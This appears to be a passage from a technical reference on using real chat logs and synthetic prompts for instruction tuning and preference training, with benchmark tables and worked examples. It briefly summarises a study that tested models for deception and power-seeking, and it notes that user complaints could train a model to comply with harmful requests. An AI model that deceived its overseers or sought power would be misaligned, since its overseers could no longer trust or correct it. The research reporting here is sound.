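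The other additions also brought more examples, so the gain isn't simply an effect of size. But like the Tülu 3 ablations, this test cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers. A further experiment suggests that chat ability needs chat data of some kind. Starting Olmo 3 Instruct from a version of the model already trained on reasoning examples raised its average over ten tests by 3.3 points but its AlpacaEval score by only 0.1.

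New answers from a strong model do not always help, however. After the instruction tuning of Olmo 3 Think, the team tried training a development version further on answers from Qwen3, a 32-billion-parameter model that scored far higher than the student (83.2 against 70.3 on average over ten tests). The student's average fell to 64.5, with a drop on every test. The team's explanation is that these answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from. A developer therefore needs to compare a new teacher with the previous teacher, and not just with the student. (The team still found a use for the Qwen3 answers by pairing them with worse ones as preference data.)

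### Reuse in 2026

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are both from Ai2, which also runs WildChat, so their use of it is little evidence of what other labs do. The published overview of NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes instruction tuning on a mixture of chat, reasoning and agentic examples (those in which a model carries out a task in several steps, often with tools). It does not name the source of the chat prompts, so it is not evidence for or against the use of public logs. Chatbot logs from 2023 could supply only part of such a mixture, because the users were talking to models without tools.

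Other researchers still train on Ai2's finished mix. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether training on stories and articles about misbehaving AI systems makes a model behave worse. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying the amount of such text. They then turned all the models into assistants in the same way, with two passes through the Olmo 3 Instruct mix of 2.15 million conversations and some multiple-choice questions.

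This is probably how many WildChat prompts now reach new models. Researchers who want a standard assistant can download the whole mix, including GPT-4.1's answers, without opening the log itself. They also inherit decisions Ai2 made for its own purposes. Tice and colleagues found that after training on this mix, the model that had already been trained on the most text about well-behaved AI became slightly more likely to choose misaligned actions. They attribute this to a mismatch between the mix's safety examples, which deal mainly with toxic or dangerous requests from users, and their own tests, which concerned deception and the pursuit of power by the AI itself.

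## Building preference data from real prompts

Preference data requires two answers to the same prompt and a good reason to rank one above the other, but neither answer has to be worth imitating, as it would for instruction tuning. Chat logs rarely contain both a second answer and a reason for the ranking, because most users see a single answer and move on. The developer can ask a judge to rank new answers, generate two answers in a way that makes one of them almost certainly worse, or use the user's next message to work out what was wrong with the logged answer.

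### Four answers and a judge

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues adapted the UltraFeedback procedure, in which GPT-4 rated four models' answers to each prompt. They updated the pool of models and used GPT-4o as the judge. For each prompt, they collected answers from four models drawn at random from the pool. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and they drew the rejected one at random from the answers with lower means.

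Suppose four models answer the question about the dense sourdough. The ratings here are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains that the dough probably needs a longer rise, and how to check | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B: long and detailed, but contains a false claim about salt | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.25 |
| C: "Let it rise for longer." | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.00 |
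| D: a general bread recipe | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |

Answer A is the chosen answer, and the rejected answer is picked from B, C and D with equal probability. The training data keeps only the order, so A's half-point lead over B counts as much as its 1.75-point lead over D. Averaging the four aspects also means that fluency can make up for a mistake. If the pool had not produced A, the model would have learned to prefer B, which contains a false claim, over C or D.

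The choice of judge made little difference when Lambert and colleagues had five models rate answers to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of ratings. The trained models' average scores ranged from 56.6 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o.

Training on a mix that included some on-policy answers, which came from Tülu 3's own instruction-tuned version, gave higher average scores than training on answers from other models only. A plausible reason is that training a model to avoid an answer it would never have written probably changes its behaviour very little.

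### What DPO does with a pair

DPO compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before this stage, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

$$s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, DPO maximises

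$$\log \sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta\, s(y_c) - \beta\, s(y_r)$$

At the start the two copies are identical, so $z = 0$ and $\sigma(z) = 0.5$. Increasing $s(y_c)$ or reducing $s(y_r)$ raises the objective. The objective's slope with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(-z)$, so a pair has less influence once the model has learned it. With $\beta = 0.1$, if $s(y_c)$ reaches 10 and $s(y_r)$ falls to −10, then $z = 2$ and the slope drops from 0.5 to 0.12. With a larger $\beta$, the slope drops this far after a smaller change in $s$, which keeps the model closer to its frozen copy.

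The objective depends only on how likely the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can rise even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls more.

Length causes a further problem, since $s(y)$ is a sum over tokens. If training makes every token of a 400-token answer 1% more likely, $s(y)$ is about 4, but the same change to a 100-token answer gives about 1. Judges often prefer longer answers, so a model can learn that length itself is good. Lambert and colleagues used a version that divides by the number of tokens in each answer, written $|y|$:

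$$\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\, s(y_c) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\, s(y_r)\right)$$

In their tests on UltraFeedback, length-normalised DPO was the only method that improved on the starting model's average of 55.7. Its best run scored 57.3, against 55.2 for standard DPO. But they reported six settings for the length-normalised version, with scores from 46.8 to 57.3, and only one for standard DPO. Training on the data three times instead of once, with the same learning rate and $\beta$, lowered the score from 57.3 to 53.4. A developer who tests a new set of prompts with badly chosen settings could easily blame the prompts for the low score.

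They also tried reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. The results were similar but slightly lower, and a run took about 28 hours on two servers, whereas DPO took four hours on one.

### New prompts, repeated prompts and reused prompts

A developer who wants more preference pairs can collect more prompts or make more pairs from each prompt. The second option requires less new data, because four rated answers to a prompt can form six pairs. Lambert and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, forming sets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. The largest set contained nearly every possible pair, yet the model trained on it performed about as well on average as the one trained on the smallest. Scores on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, fell slightly as the number of pairs per prompt increased.

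Scores on several tests improved noticeably as the number of unique prompts grew, while six preference pairs built from the same prompt teach a model little more than one does. This is a good argument for using large chat logs, which are one of the cheapest sources of unused prompts.

Prompts also differ in whether the model has already seen them in instruction tuning. Lambert and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts from their instruction-tuning mix with unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts led to slightly better results.

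With WildChat, the result was the opposite. The table gives the average score of several preference mixes. Each mix includes prompts from instruction tuning and two sets of prompts with explicit constraints, one of which comes from WildChat.

| Added to the mix | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.59 |
| Unused WildChat prompts | 61.76 |
| UltraFeedback prompts | 61.83 |
| UltraFeedback prompts and reused WildChat prompts | 62.27 |
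| UltraFeedback prompts and both kinds of WildChat prompts | 61.55 |

Adding the reused WildChat prompts to the UltraFeedback ones raised the average by 0.44 points, but adding the unused ones as well lowered it by 0.72. Both changes are small, and the published results also list a score of 61.25 for what appears to be the same mix that scored 62.27. If that was a second run, chance alone could explain both changes.

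The number of prompts may also explain the result. The final Tülu 3 data has 17,207 pairs built from reused WildChat prompts and 82,783 from unused ones. If the ablations used the same sets, adding the unused prompts made the mix much larger and shifted it towards general chat, while most of the tests measured other skills. The experiment would then provide little evidence about whether reusing prompts is better.

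Lambert and colleagues added the unused WildChat pairs to the 70-billion-parameter model's mix but not to the 8-billion-parameter model's. Pairs labelled as WildChat make up about 10% of the smaller model's 271,409 pairs and a third of the larger model's 334,302. Compared with training on UltraFeedback, the final mixes raised the average score by 1.8 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger. The team suspected that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than it.

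### Keeping unsafe prompts for comparison

To train Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA combined prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M with synthetic prompts and split them into non-overlapping sets for instruction tuning and preference training (*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, 2024). It removed LMSYS prompts flagged as potentially unsafe from the instruction-tuning set but kept them in the preference set.

These prompts suit preference training better than instruction tuning because preference training can use bad answers. If a user asks for help with stalking someone, an instruction-tuning example needs a good refusal, and the model is trained to imitate any harmful answer that slips through. In a preference pair, the harmful answer can be the rejected one, so the model learns both what to do and what to avoid, provided that the judge ranks the answers correctly.

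A judge that mainly rewards helpfulness might choose a harmful answer over a safe one. NVIDIA's reward model for ranking answers scores helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but has no separate score for safety. It still picked the better answer in 91.5% of the safety comparisons in RewardBench, a test in which a judge chooses between a good and a bad answer. A developer with a weaker judge would benefit from checking its choices on unsafe prompts by hand.

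NVIDIA also used the other log, ShareGPT, to make preference prompts with two user turns. An early version of NVIDIA's model wrote the reply to the first message and then the follow-up question. This avoids follow-ups that don't match the reply, but it means only the first message came from a real user.

### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

Ai2 did not use a judge for Olmo 3 Think. It had too few open reasoning models for a varied pool, so it generated every chosen answer with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and every rejected answer with the 0.6-billion-parameter version. This approach, called delta learning, relies on the difference between the two answers, not on the quality of the better one. About a fifth of the 200,000 prompts (40,701) came from WildChat.

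When Ai2 used the strong model's answers for further instruction tuning, Olmo 3 got worse. The same answers improved it when Ai2 paired them with worse answers, as the rows below show. The scores are for a 7-billion-parameter development version, and the average covers ten tests.

| Model | Average | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 83.2 | 71.0 | 87.4 |
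| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.1 | 15.2 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 before preference training | 70.3 | 58.8 | 79.7 |
| After imitating the strong answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on strong and weak answers | 72.9 | 66.3 | 75.2 |

This is likely because imitation trains the student to copy everything in the strong model's answers, including habits worse than the student's own. DPO trains mainly on the differences between the two answers, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model makes many reasoning mistakes that the larger model avoids.

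However, the IFEval score fell by 4.5 points. The two Qwen3 models were closer on IFEval than on any of the other nine tests, so their answers may have taught less about following exact instructions. Model size is also only a rough guide to which answer to an ordinary chat prompt is better. Nobody checked whether the large model gave better advice about sourdough, and the small model may sometimes have answered easy questions more clearly.

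For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 combined pairs of this kind with pairs ranked by a GPT judge and with synthetic multi-turn conversations. It also tried to keep the pairs from favouring long answers. The preference data includes 30,248 WildChat prompts. Preference training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score from 21.8 to 43.3.

Ai2 then used everyday questions in reinforcement learning too, although no program can check the answers. It included 7,129 prompts from WildChat-4.8M in the data for Olmo 3 Think and had Qwen3 score the model's answers to open-ended questions between 0 and 1. This method requires no stored preference pairs, only prompts and a judge the developer trusts.

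### Training the judge on user prompts

Real prompts can also help train a better judge. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained one without human ratings by creating pairs in which the worse answer is known in advance. A language model writes a normal answer to a user's prompt, then changes the prompt slightly and writes a good answer to the changed version. For the sourdough question, the changed version might be "my sourdough tastes too sour, what am I doing wrong". The second answer may be accurate and well written, but it is the worse response to the original prompt because it answers a different question.

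The judge starts as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. It receives both answers in random order and makes 15 attempts to explain which is better. If at least one attempt reaches the right verdict, the software keeps a correct explanation as a training example. Otherwise, it discards the pair. The researchers fine-tune Llama 3 on these explanations, then use the improved judge to produce explanations for the next round.

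Wang and colleagues had a model sort WildChat prompts into categories and kept 20,582 that required reasoning, because they expected these to be more challenging. After five rounds of training, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4 to 88.3. Training with the same method on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 human-rated examples, reached 87.0.

The choice of prompts seems to have mattered. After one round of training, the judge scored 83.5 with reasoning prompts from WildChat and 79.4 with coding prompts from the same log. Most of the advantage came from a group of difficult chat comparisons, where the scores were 70.6 and 55.9. Making the worse answer plausible also mattered. When the researchers simply asked for a bad answer to the original prompt, the judge scored only 80.7.

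However, RewardBench may exaggerate the improvement. The trained judge agreed with human judgments on 78.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding ties, up from 77.8% before training. A judge can get much better at spotting answers to the wrong question without learning much about which of two relevant answers people prefer.

### How much feedback a log contains

None of these methods uses what the original user thought of the answer. Yet the logs contain some evidence of it, because people complain, ask for changes and occasionally say thank you. Estimates of how often they do this vary widely:

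- *WildReward* (2026), which describes a reward model trained on such reactions, reports that about 82% of 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat were neutral and 17% were negative.
- Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified 26.5% of all WildChat user messages as further attempts with feedback, or about 36% of those after the opening prompt. Only 1.25% of all messages were positive.
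- *WildFeedback* gives a figure for conversations, not messages. About 12.8% of 148,715 conversations with several turns contained a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

Much of the disagreement must come from definitions. Jin and colleagues counted users who clarified or refined their request, whether or not they criticised the answer. If the baker writes "I'm using rye flour, by the way", the message adds useful information but does not mean the first answer was bad.

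The estimates do agree that praise is rare. Complete preference pairs, in which a user rejects one answer and approves of its replacement, are even rarer. *DRIFT* (2025), which trains models on user dissatisfaction, identifies only 491 such cases in data derived from WildChat. Methods that learn from users' reactions therefore have to generate the better answer rather than take it from the logs.

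### WildFeedback

*WildFeedback* does this with GPT-4. Suppose the baker responds to a page of advice with "too long, just tell me the most likely cause". GPT-4 classifies the message as expressing dissatisfaction, using nine criteria such as factual errors, insufficient detail and requests for revision. It then summarises what the user wants, in this case a short diagnosis. The conversation before the disappointing answer becomes the prompt, and that answer becomes the rejected one. GPT-4 writes the chosen answer, following the summary as an instruction.

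This produced 20,281 pairs, each with a rejected answer that a real user disliked and a chosen answer that the user never saw. The first step is also imperfect. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators at 0.69 on satisfaction but only 0.50 on dissatisfaction, which matters most here. The annotators agreed with one another about as well, so the messages are often ambiguous.

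In a second version, the model being trained writes both answers, one with the summary and one without. Smaller models often failed to follow the summary. Only about half of their preferred answers matched what the user wanted, compared with more than 70% of GPT-4's. The researchers therefore discarded the pairs that failed a check, which left 9,194 to 11,509 pairs, depending on the model.

To test the data, the researchers trained three small models on each version and compared them with models trained on 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts with new answers. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

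| Model | Before | UltraFeedback, own answers | WildFeedback, own answers | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 answers | WildFeedback, GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 28.8 | 30.1 | 32.2 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 38.3 | 42.6 | 40.6 | 39.4 |

WildFeedback scored higher in five of the six comparisons, usually by about two points. It also scored higher in all six on Arena-Hard, though by only 0.3 points in two of them. But the datasets differed in their prompts as well as in the source of their preferences. WildFeedback's prompts are longer and include earlier turns of the conversation, so its lead could come from the prompts alone. A fairer test would give the same WildChat prompts to an ordinary judge and ignore the users' reactions.

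A stronger argument for using reactions is that LLM judges don't always prefer the answers that users prefer. When GPT-4 compared WildFeedback's answers without seeing the summary of the user's preferences, it often favoured the answer written without that summary. When it had the summary as a checklist, its choices moved closer to what users had asked for. A standard pipeline with GPT-4 as the judge could therefore have labelled the long sourdough answer as better, even though the user had complained about it.

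### Rewriting answers in response to complaints

Jin and colleagues ran something close to the fairer test. They kept only the users' messages from WildChat and replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Where a user had given feedback, they had Llama revise its answer using that feedback, then paired the revised answer with the original as preference data. As a control, they had Llama write new answers without giving it the earlier answer or the feedback.

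In a second method, they summarised each user's past conversations in a short description, or persona. Llama wrote 64 answers to each request, and a reward model scored them for that user. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. The control for this method used the same prompts, but its reward model did not see the persona.

The table shows win rates and scores for the resulting models. In UserEval, a judge who knows a user's history compares the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones.

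| Training | UserEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Llama's own | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model without persona | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

The users' feedback added 5.7 points on UserEval but only about one point on the standard tests. Most of the improvement appeared without it. The persona had a similar effect, adding 3.4 points on UserEval and almost nothing elsewhere. This makes sense because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard do not involve a particular user whose taste the model could learn. Feedback from a log therefore looks most useful for adapting a model to individual users. For general chat ability, the prompts and a good reward model seem to account for most of the improvement.

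The raw feedback was also too noisy to use directly. Jin and colleagues discarded pairs of low overall quality and rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, so the reward model's scores helped determine which user feedback was used. In an ablation without this filtering, guided rewrites improved the user-based score by 2.5 points and the standard tests by 3.3. With filtering, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7.

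User feedback needs some filtering. *WildReward* notes that users complain when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. Treating every complaint as valid would teach the model to comply. Users who dispute correct facts create a similar problem. For *WildFeedback*, the researchers added an instruction that the preferred answer should be safe, but they acknowledge that this is not foolproof. They also warn that people are more likely to react when they are dissatisfied, so the data contains little information about answers that users accepted without comment.

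Learning from many people also helps. Jin and colleagues trained one model on conversations from 1,268 users and another on the same amount of data from only 10. The first model did better on UserEval. Limiting the number of conversations per user, which is useful for removing bots, probably helps for this reason too.

### Learning from the next message without pairs

A more recent method dispenses with the second answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a model can usually correct itself once it has read the user's complaint. They show the model the logged answer twice, first with only the conversation before it and then with the user's next message added. Each token of the answer then has two probabilities, $p_1$ without the next message and $p_2$ with it, and the training signal for that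 token is

$$A = \log p_2 - \log p_1$$

Training makes tokens with a positive $A$ more likely and those with a negative $A$ less likely.

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user objects to the extra words. Given the objection, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them. A preference pair would treat the whole answer as bad, including the "yes". If the user instead changes the subject, that message should have little effect on the probabilities, so the model should learn little from it.

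Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, keeping the original GPT answers. Most of the gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval. The 4-billion-parameter version gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on Arena-Hard's mathematics and coding questions. The version of Olmo 3 Instruct that had already been through DPO gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, so users' reactions were still useful after ordinary preference training. The models learned from reactions to GPT's answers rather than their own. A company that runs its own chatbot could apply the method to its current model's conversations, where users would complain about mistakes the model still makes.

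## Real prompts compared with synthetic ones

All the methods described so far start from something a person typed. Developers can also have a language model write the prompts, which avoids bot traffic, stray email addresses and disputes over consent. The disadvantages are harder to establish because many of the experiments changed the answers along with the prompts.

### Five ways to generate a prompt

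Self-Instruct, from 2022, starts with a small pool of human-written tasks. It picks a few at random, shows them to a language model as examples and asks for new ones in the same format. New tasks that differ enough from the existing ones join the pool, and later rounds can use them as examples.

Evol-Instruct uses a model to make an existing prompt more complex, for instance by adding a condition. It can then repeat the process on the result.

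In persona methods, a model is given a description of an imaginary person and writes a prompt that suits them. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues took about 250,000 short descriptions from Persona Hub, a public collection. They gave GPT-4o one description at a time, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and asked it to create a coding or mathematics problem. For prompts with exact instructions, they also gave it one of 33 handwritten examples.

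*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates prompts without using examples or personas. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text in which special markers show whose turn it is. Given only the marker that opens the user's turn, the model continues the text by writing something a user might ask. The software then adds the marker for the assistant's turn, and the model answers its own question. This works surprisingly well, given that instruction tuning usually trains a model only on the answers. Xu and colleagues suspect that models retain some memory of the prompts used in that training.

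Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024) train a model to write prompts from keywords as part of SynPO, the method described in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*. During training, the model receives two keywords from an existing prompt and one from an unrelated prompt, and learns to reconstruct the first prompt and ignore words that don't fit. The trained model then writes each new prompt from three keywords in a paragraph of web text, and there are so many such paragraphs that the supply of prompts is practically endless.

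The table shows what each method might produce on the subject of bread. The prompts are invented.

| Method | What the model receives | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | A few handwritten cooking tasks | Suggest a bread recipe for a beginner. |
| Evol-Instruct | "Suggest a bread recipe for a beginner." | Suggest a bread recipe for a beginner who has no oven and cannot eat wheat. |
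| Persona | A nurse who bakes at weekends, and a request for a mathematics problem | A nurse bakes 3 loaves every Saturday, using 450 g of flour for each. How many weeks will 10 kg last? |
| Magpie | The marker that opens a user's turn | What is the difference between baking soda and baking powder? |
| SynPO | "steam", "crust", "oven" | Explain how steam in the oven affects a loaf's crust. |

### Real prompts inside synthetic data

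Many synthetic prompts are derived from real ones. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) starts from 4,000 prompts that a quality filter selected from 20,000 WildChat prompts. A model reads two prompts from the same category, lists what they have in common, plans a new prompt and writes it. Pairing prompts within a category avoids unnatural combinations, such as a prompt that is half story request and half coding question.

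SynPO's prompt generator was also trained partly on user prompts. Its 18,000 training prompts come from UltraFeedback, including the ShareGPT portion that the Tülu 3 team rejected. A developer who shares that team's objection would have to check where a prompt generator's seed prompts came from, and the documentation for a synthetic dataset may not include this.

Nobody outside Meta can trace where Magpie's questions come from, because Meta has not published the data it used to turn Llama 3 into a chat model. If Xu and colleagues are right that the model retains the prompts in that data, Magpie's questions may be loose imitations of ones that real people wrote.

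"Synthetic" can also refer to the answers alone. NVIDIA reports that its pipeline synthesised over 98% of the data used to align Nemotron-4, but that share includes newly generated answers to real prompts from LMSYS and ShareGPT. The only human data it counts separately is about 20,000 annotated examples.

### What Tülu 3 lost without each kind

The Tülu 3 ablations mentioned at the start of this reference removed real and synthetic prompts separately from the same instruction-tuning mix. The persona data in the table includes three datasets for mathematics, one for Python and one for exact instructions.

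| | Full mix | Without WildChat | Without persona data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts removed | – | 100,000 (11%) | 284,919 (30%) |
| Average of 12 tests | 60.1 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 70.1 | 53.6 |
| BigBenchHard | 67.9 | 65.6 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 85.3 | 84.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 31.8 | 30.1 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 95.2 | 93.9 |

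Chance alone is unlikely to explain either drop in the average. When Lambert and colleagues trained the full mix with five different random seeds, the average varied only from 59.8 to 60.1. The published model is the best of those five runs, so a fairer starting point is their mean of 59.9. From there, the model lost 1.0 point without WildChat and 1.3 without the persona data. (The same reasoning would not work for the 70-billion-parameter model, whose average varied from 70.0 to 72.6 over three seeds.)

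The two losses are very different. The loss from removing the persona data is entirely on IFEval, and the average of the other eleven tests is practically the same with the data (58.9) as without it (59.0). The model was trained on instruction prompts that the team had generated from the 25 types of constraint IFEval defines, so the 19-point difference probably exaggerates how much better it became at following instructions in general.

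The nearly 220,000 persona mathematics problems seem to have added little to mathematics performance. Removing all the persona data lowered the MATH score by 1.4 points and raised the GSM8K score by 0.6, although the team lists GSM8K among the skills that suffered. The mix still had about 114,000 other mathematics prompts, which may have been enough to maintain performance.

Removing WildChat did less damage to any one skill other than chat, but it lowered ten of the twelve scores. The average of the eleven tests other than AlpacaEval fell by 0.9 points. That is a lot for a tenth of the prompts, and it suggests that varied conversations help with skills other than chat. Some of the loss may be due to having less data, since the team found that average performance rose as it used more of the mix. But the persona ablation removed almost three times as many prompts without lowering the average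 of those eleven tests, so quantity can't be the whole explanation.

The safety score may be higher without WildChat because some of GPT-4's logged replies complied with requests that models are supposed to refuse in the safety tests. Removing WildChat also increased the share of safety prompts in the mix from 11.8% to 13.2%, but this seems a less likely cause, because removing the persona data increased that share to 17.0% and safety rose by only 0.8 points.

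Neither experiment replaced the removed prompts with an equal number of others. The results show what each dataset contributed to this particular mix, but not whether 100,000 synthetic chat prompts could have had the same effect as WildChat.

### Are synthetic prompts easier?

NVIDIA used Mixtral, an open model, to generate most of the synthetic prompts for Nemotron-4. It asked Mixtral for broad topics and then for subtopics, and added some topics of its own, for a total of 3,000. Mixtral then wrote questions about each topic. These were usually very short at first, so NVIDIA asked for more detail in a second step.

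NVIDIA then had Mixtral answer both these synthetic prompts and real ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and used its own reward model to score every answer for helpfulness. The answers to the synthetic prompts scored higher on average. NVIDIA concluded that the LMSYS prompts were more difficult and complex, since simple requests are easier to answer helpfully.

A low score can also have other explanations. If a user types "fix this" and forgets to paste anything, no answer can be very helpful, even though the request isn't difficult. A polite refusal of a dangerous request may score badly for helpfulness even when it is the right answer. Mixtral also had an advantage on the synthetic prompts because it wrote them, and a model will rarely write prompts about subjects its training data didn't cover.

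The filter that Yu and colleagues used provides an indirect test of whether difficult prompts are valuable for training. For each prompt, a model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the lowest score becomes the prompt's rating. The filter keeps the prompts with the highest ratings, so it tends to remove those that NVIDIA would consider difficult. With WildChat prompts, the filter raised the average score from 46.8 to 50.7, whereas it should have lowered the score if the prompts' difficulty were valuable. It added only 1.7 points for Self-Instruct prompts and 0.8 for CoT-Self-Instruct prompts. Yu and colleagues attribute the larger gain with WildChat to noise in the human data.

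So noise probably also explains a good part of the difference that NVIDIA measured. It may not explain all of it, because the student in this test was an 8-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might learn more from prompts that a small model answers badly. The WildChat score on Arena-Hard, one of the four tests in the average, also fell slightly after filtering, from 42.6 to 41.7. Arena-Hard is made of difficult user questions.

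The synthetic prompts from CoT-Self-Instruct tended to be more complex than the human prompts and to draw longer answers. The difficulty of a synthetic prompt depends on the instructions given to its generator, and NVIDIA's generator mostly produced questions about topics from a list.

A more direct test would be to have several models of increasing strength answer both sets of prompts. If the real prompts are difficult, the difference between scores on the two sets should shrink as models get stronger. If many of the real prompts are as vague as "fix this", even the best model will score poorly on them.

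### Magpie against the chat logs

Magpie seems at first to show that synthetic prompts are better. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model, Llama 3 8B, on various public datasets and on their own dataset. The AlpacaEval column gives length-controlled win rates.

| Training data | Source of the prompts | Source of the answers | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
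| ShareGPT | Users | ChatGPT | 112,000 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| WildChat | Users | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| Evol-Instruct | Model | ChatGPT | 143,000 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| UltraChat | Model | ChatGPT | 208,000 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| Self-Instruct | Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | 100,000 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 |
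| The same Magpie prompts | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen2, 7 billion | 300,000 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | Llama 3, 70 billion | Llama 3, 70 billion | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 |

Magpie's students did far better than those trained on either log, with less than half as many conversations as WildChat. But they learned from Llama 3's answers, while the other students learned from those of older OpenAI models. In the row with Qwen2's answers to the same Magpie prompts, the AlpacaEval score is 7.7 points lower, a drop nearly as large as Magpie's 8.0-point lead over WildChat.

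Xu and colleagues call this a slight drop and conclude that Magpie's success depends little on which model writes the answers. That is hard to accept for AlpacaEval, where the student model lost a third of its score. The Arena-Hard results support them better, because the student lost only 1.2 points and stayed 5 points ahead of the one trained on WildChat. But some of that lead may also come from Qwen2's answers, since Qwen2 was newer than the models that had answered WildChat's users.

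Three of the other datasets have answers from ChatGPT, so they are easier to compare. ShareGPT, which has real prompts, scored higher on both tests than Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, although it was the smallest of the three. The gaps are only 1.2 to 2.9 points, and the ChatGPT versions may have differed, but the comparison suggests that real prompts work better.

The method used to generate synthetic prompts can make a bigger difference than any of this. Xu and colleagues compared 100,000 Magpie examples with a Self-Instruct dataset of the same size, both written by the same Llama model. Magpie scored 20.2 on AlpacaEval and Self-Instruct scored 7.2. They found that most of the Self-Instruct prompts copied the patterns of the seed tasks. A developer who gets poor results from one method has therefore learned little about synthetic prompts in general.

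Magpie models scored well on chat benchmarks but had weaknesses elsewhere. Lambert and colleagues tested a public 8-billion-parameter Magpie model alongside Tülu 3. It scored 49.0 on AlpacaEval, compared with Tülu 3's 34.5, but only 38.8 on IFEval (against 82.4) and 5.1 on MATH (against 43.7). They note that some of the lowest scores in this comparison came from failures to follow the required answer format. Xu and colleagues had also noticed weak reasoning, which they attributed to the small number of reasoning problems among Magpie's prompts. After they added 150,000 mathematics, coding and reasoning examples, the GSM8K score of the model trained on Magpie-Pro rose from 47.9 to 63.1.

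### Holding the teacher and the size fixed

Three studies come closer to isolating the effect of the prompts. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, took the opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M and removed toxic conversations and duplicates, which left 453,889 prompts. They had two open-weight models answer these prompts. They chose these models because each had also written the prompts and answers for a public Magpie dataset. They then reduced their own data to the size of the Magpie data and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set.

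Yu and colleagues compared prompts from different sources for preference training, using 5,000 pairs in every dataset. A chat version of the same Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and one reward model chose the better and worse answers. Dong and colleagues ran a similar comparison using Llama 3 and 20,000 prompts from each source.

| Study and test | Number of examples | Collected prompts | Synthetic prompts |
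|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, MT-Bench, answers from Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | 49,052 | LMSYS 6.20 | Magpie 5.61 |
| Ma and colleagues, MT-Bench, answers from Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 200,000 | LMSYS 6.50 | Magpie 5.82 |
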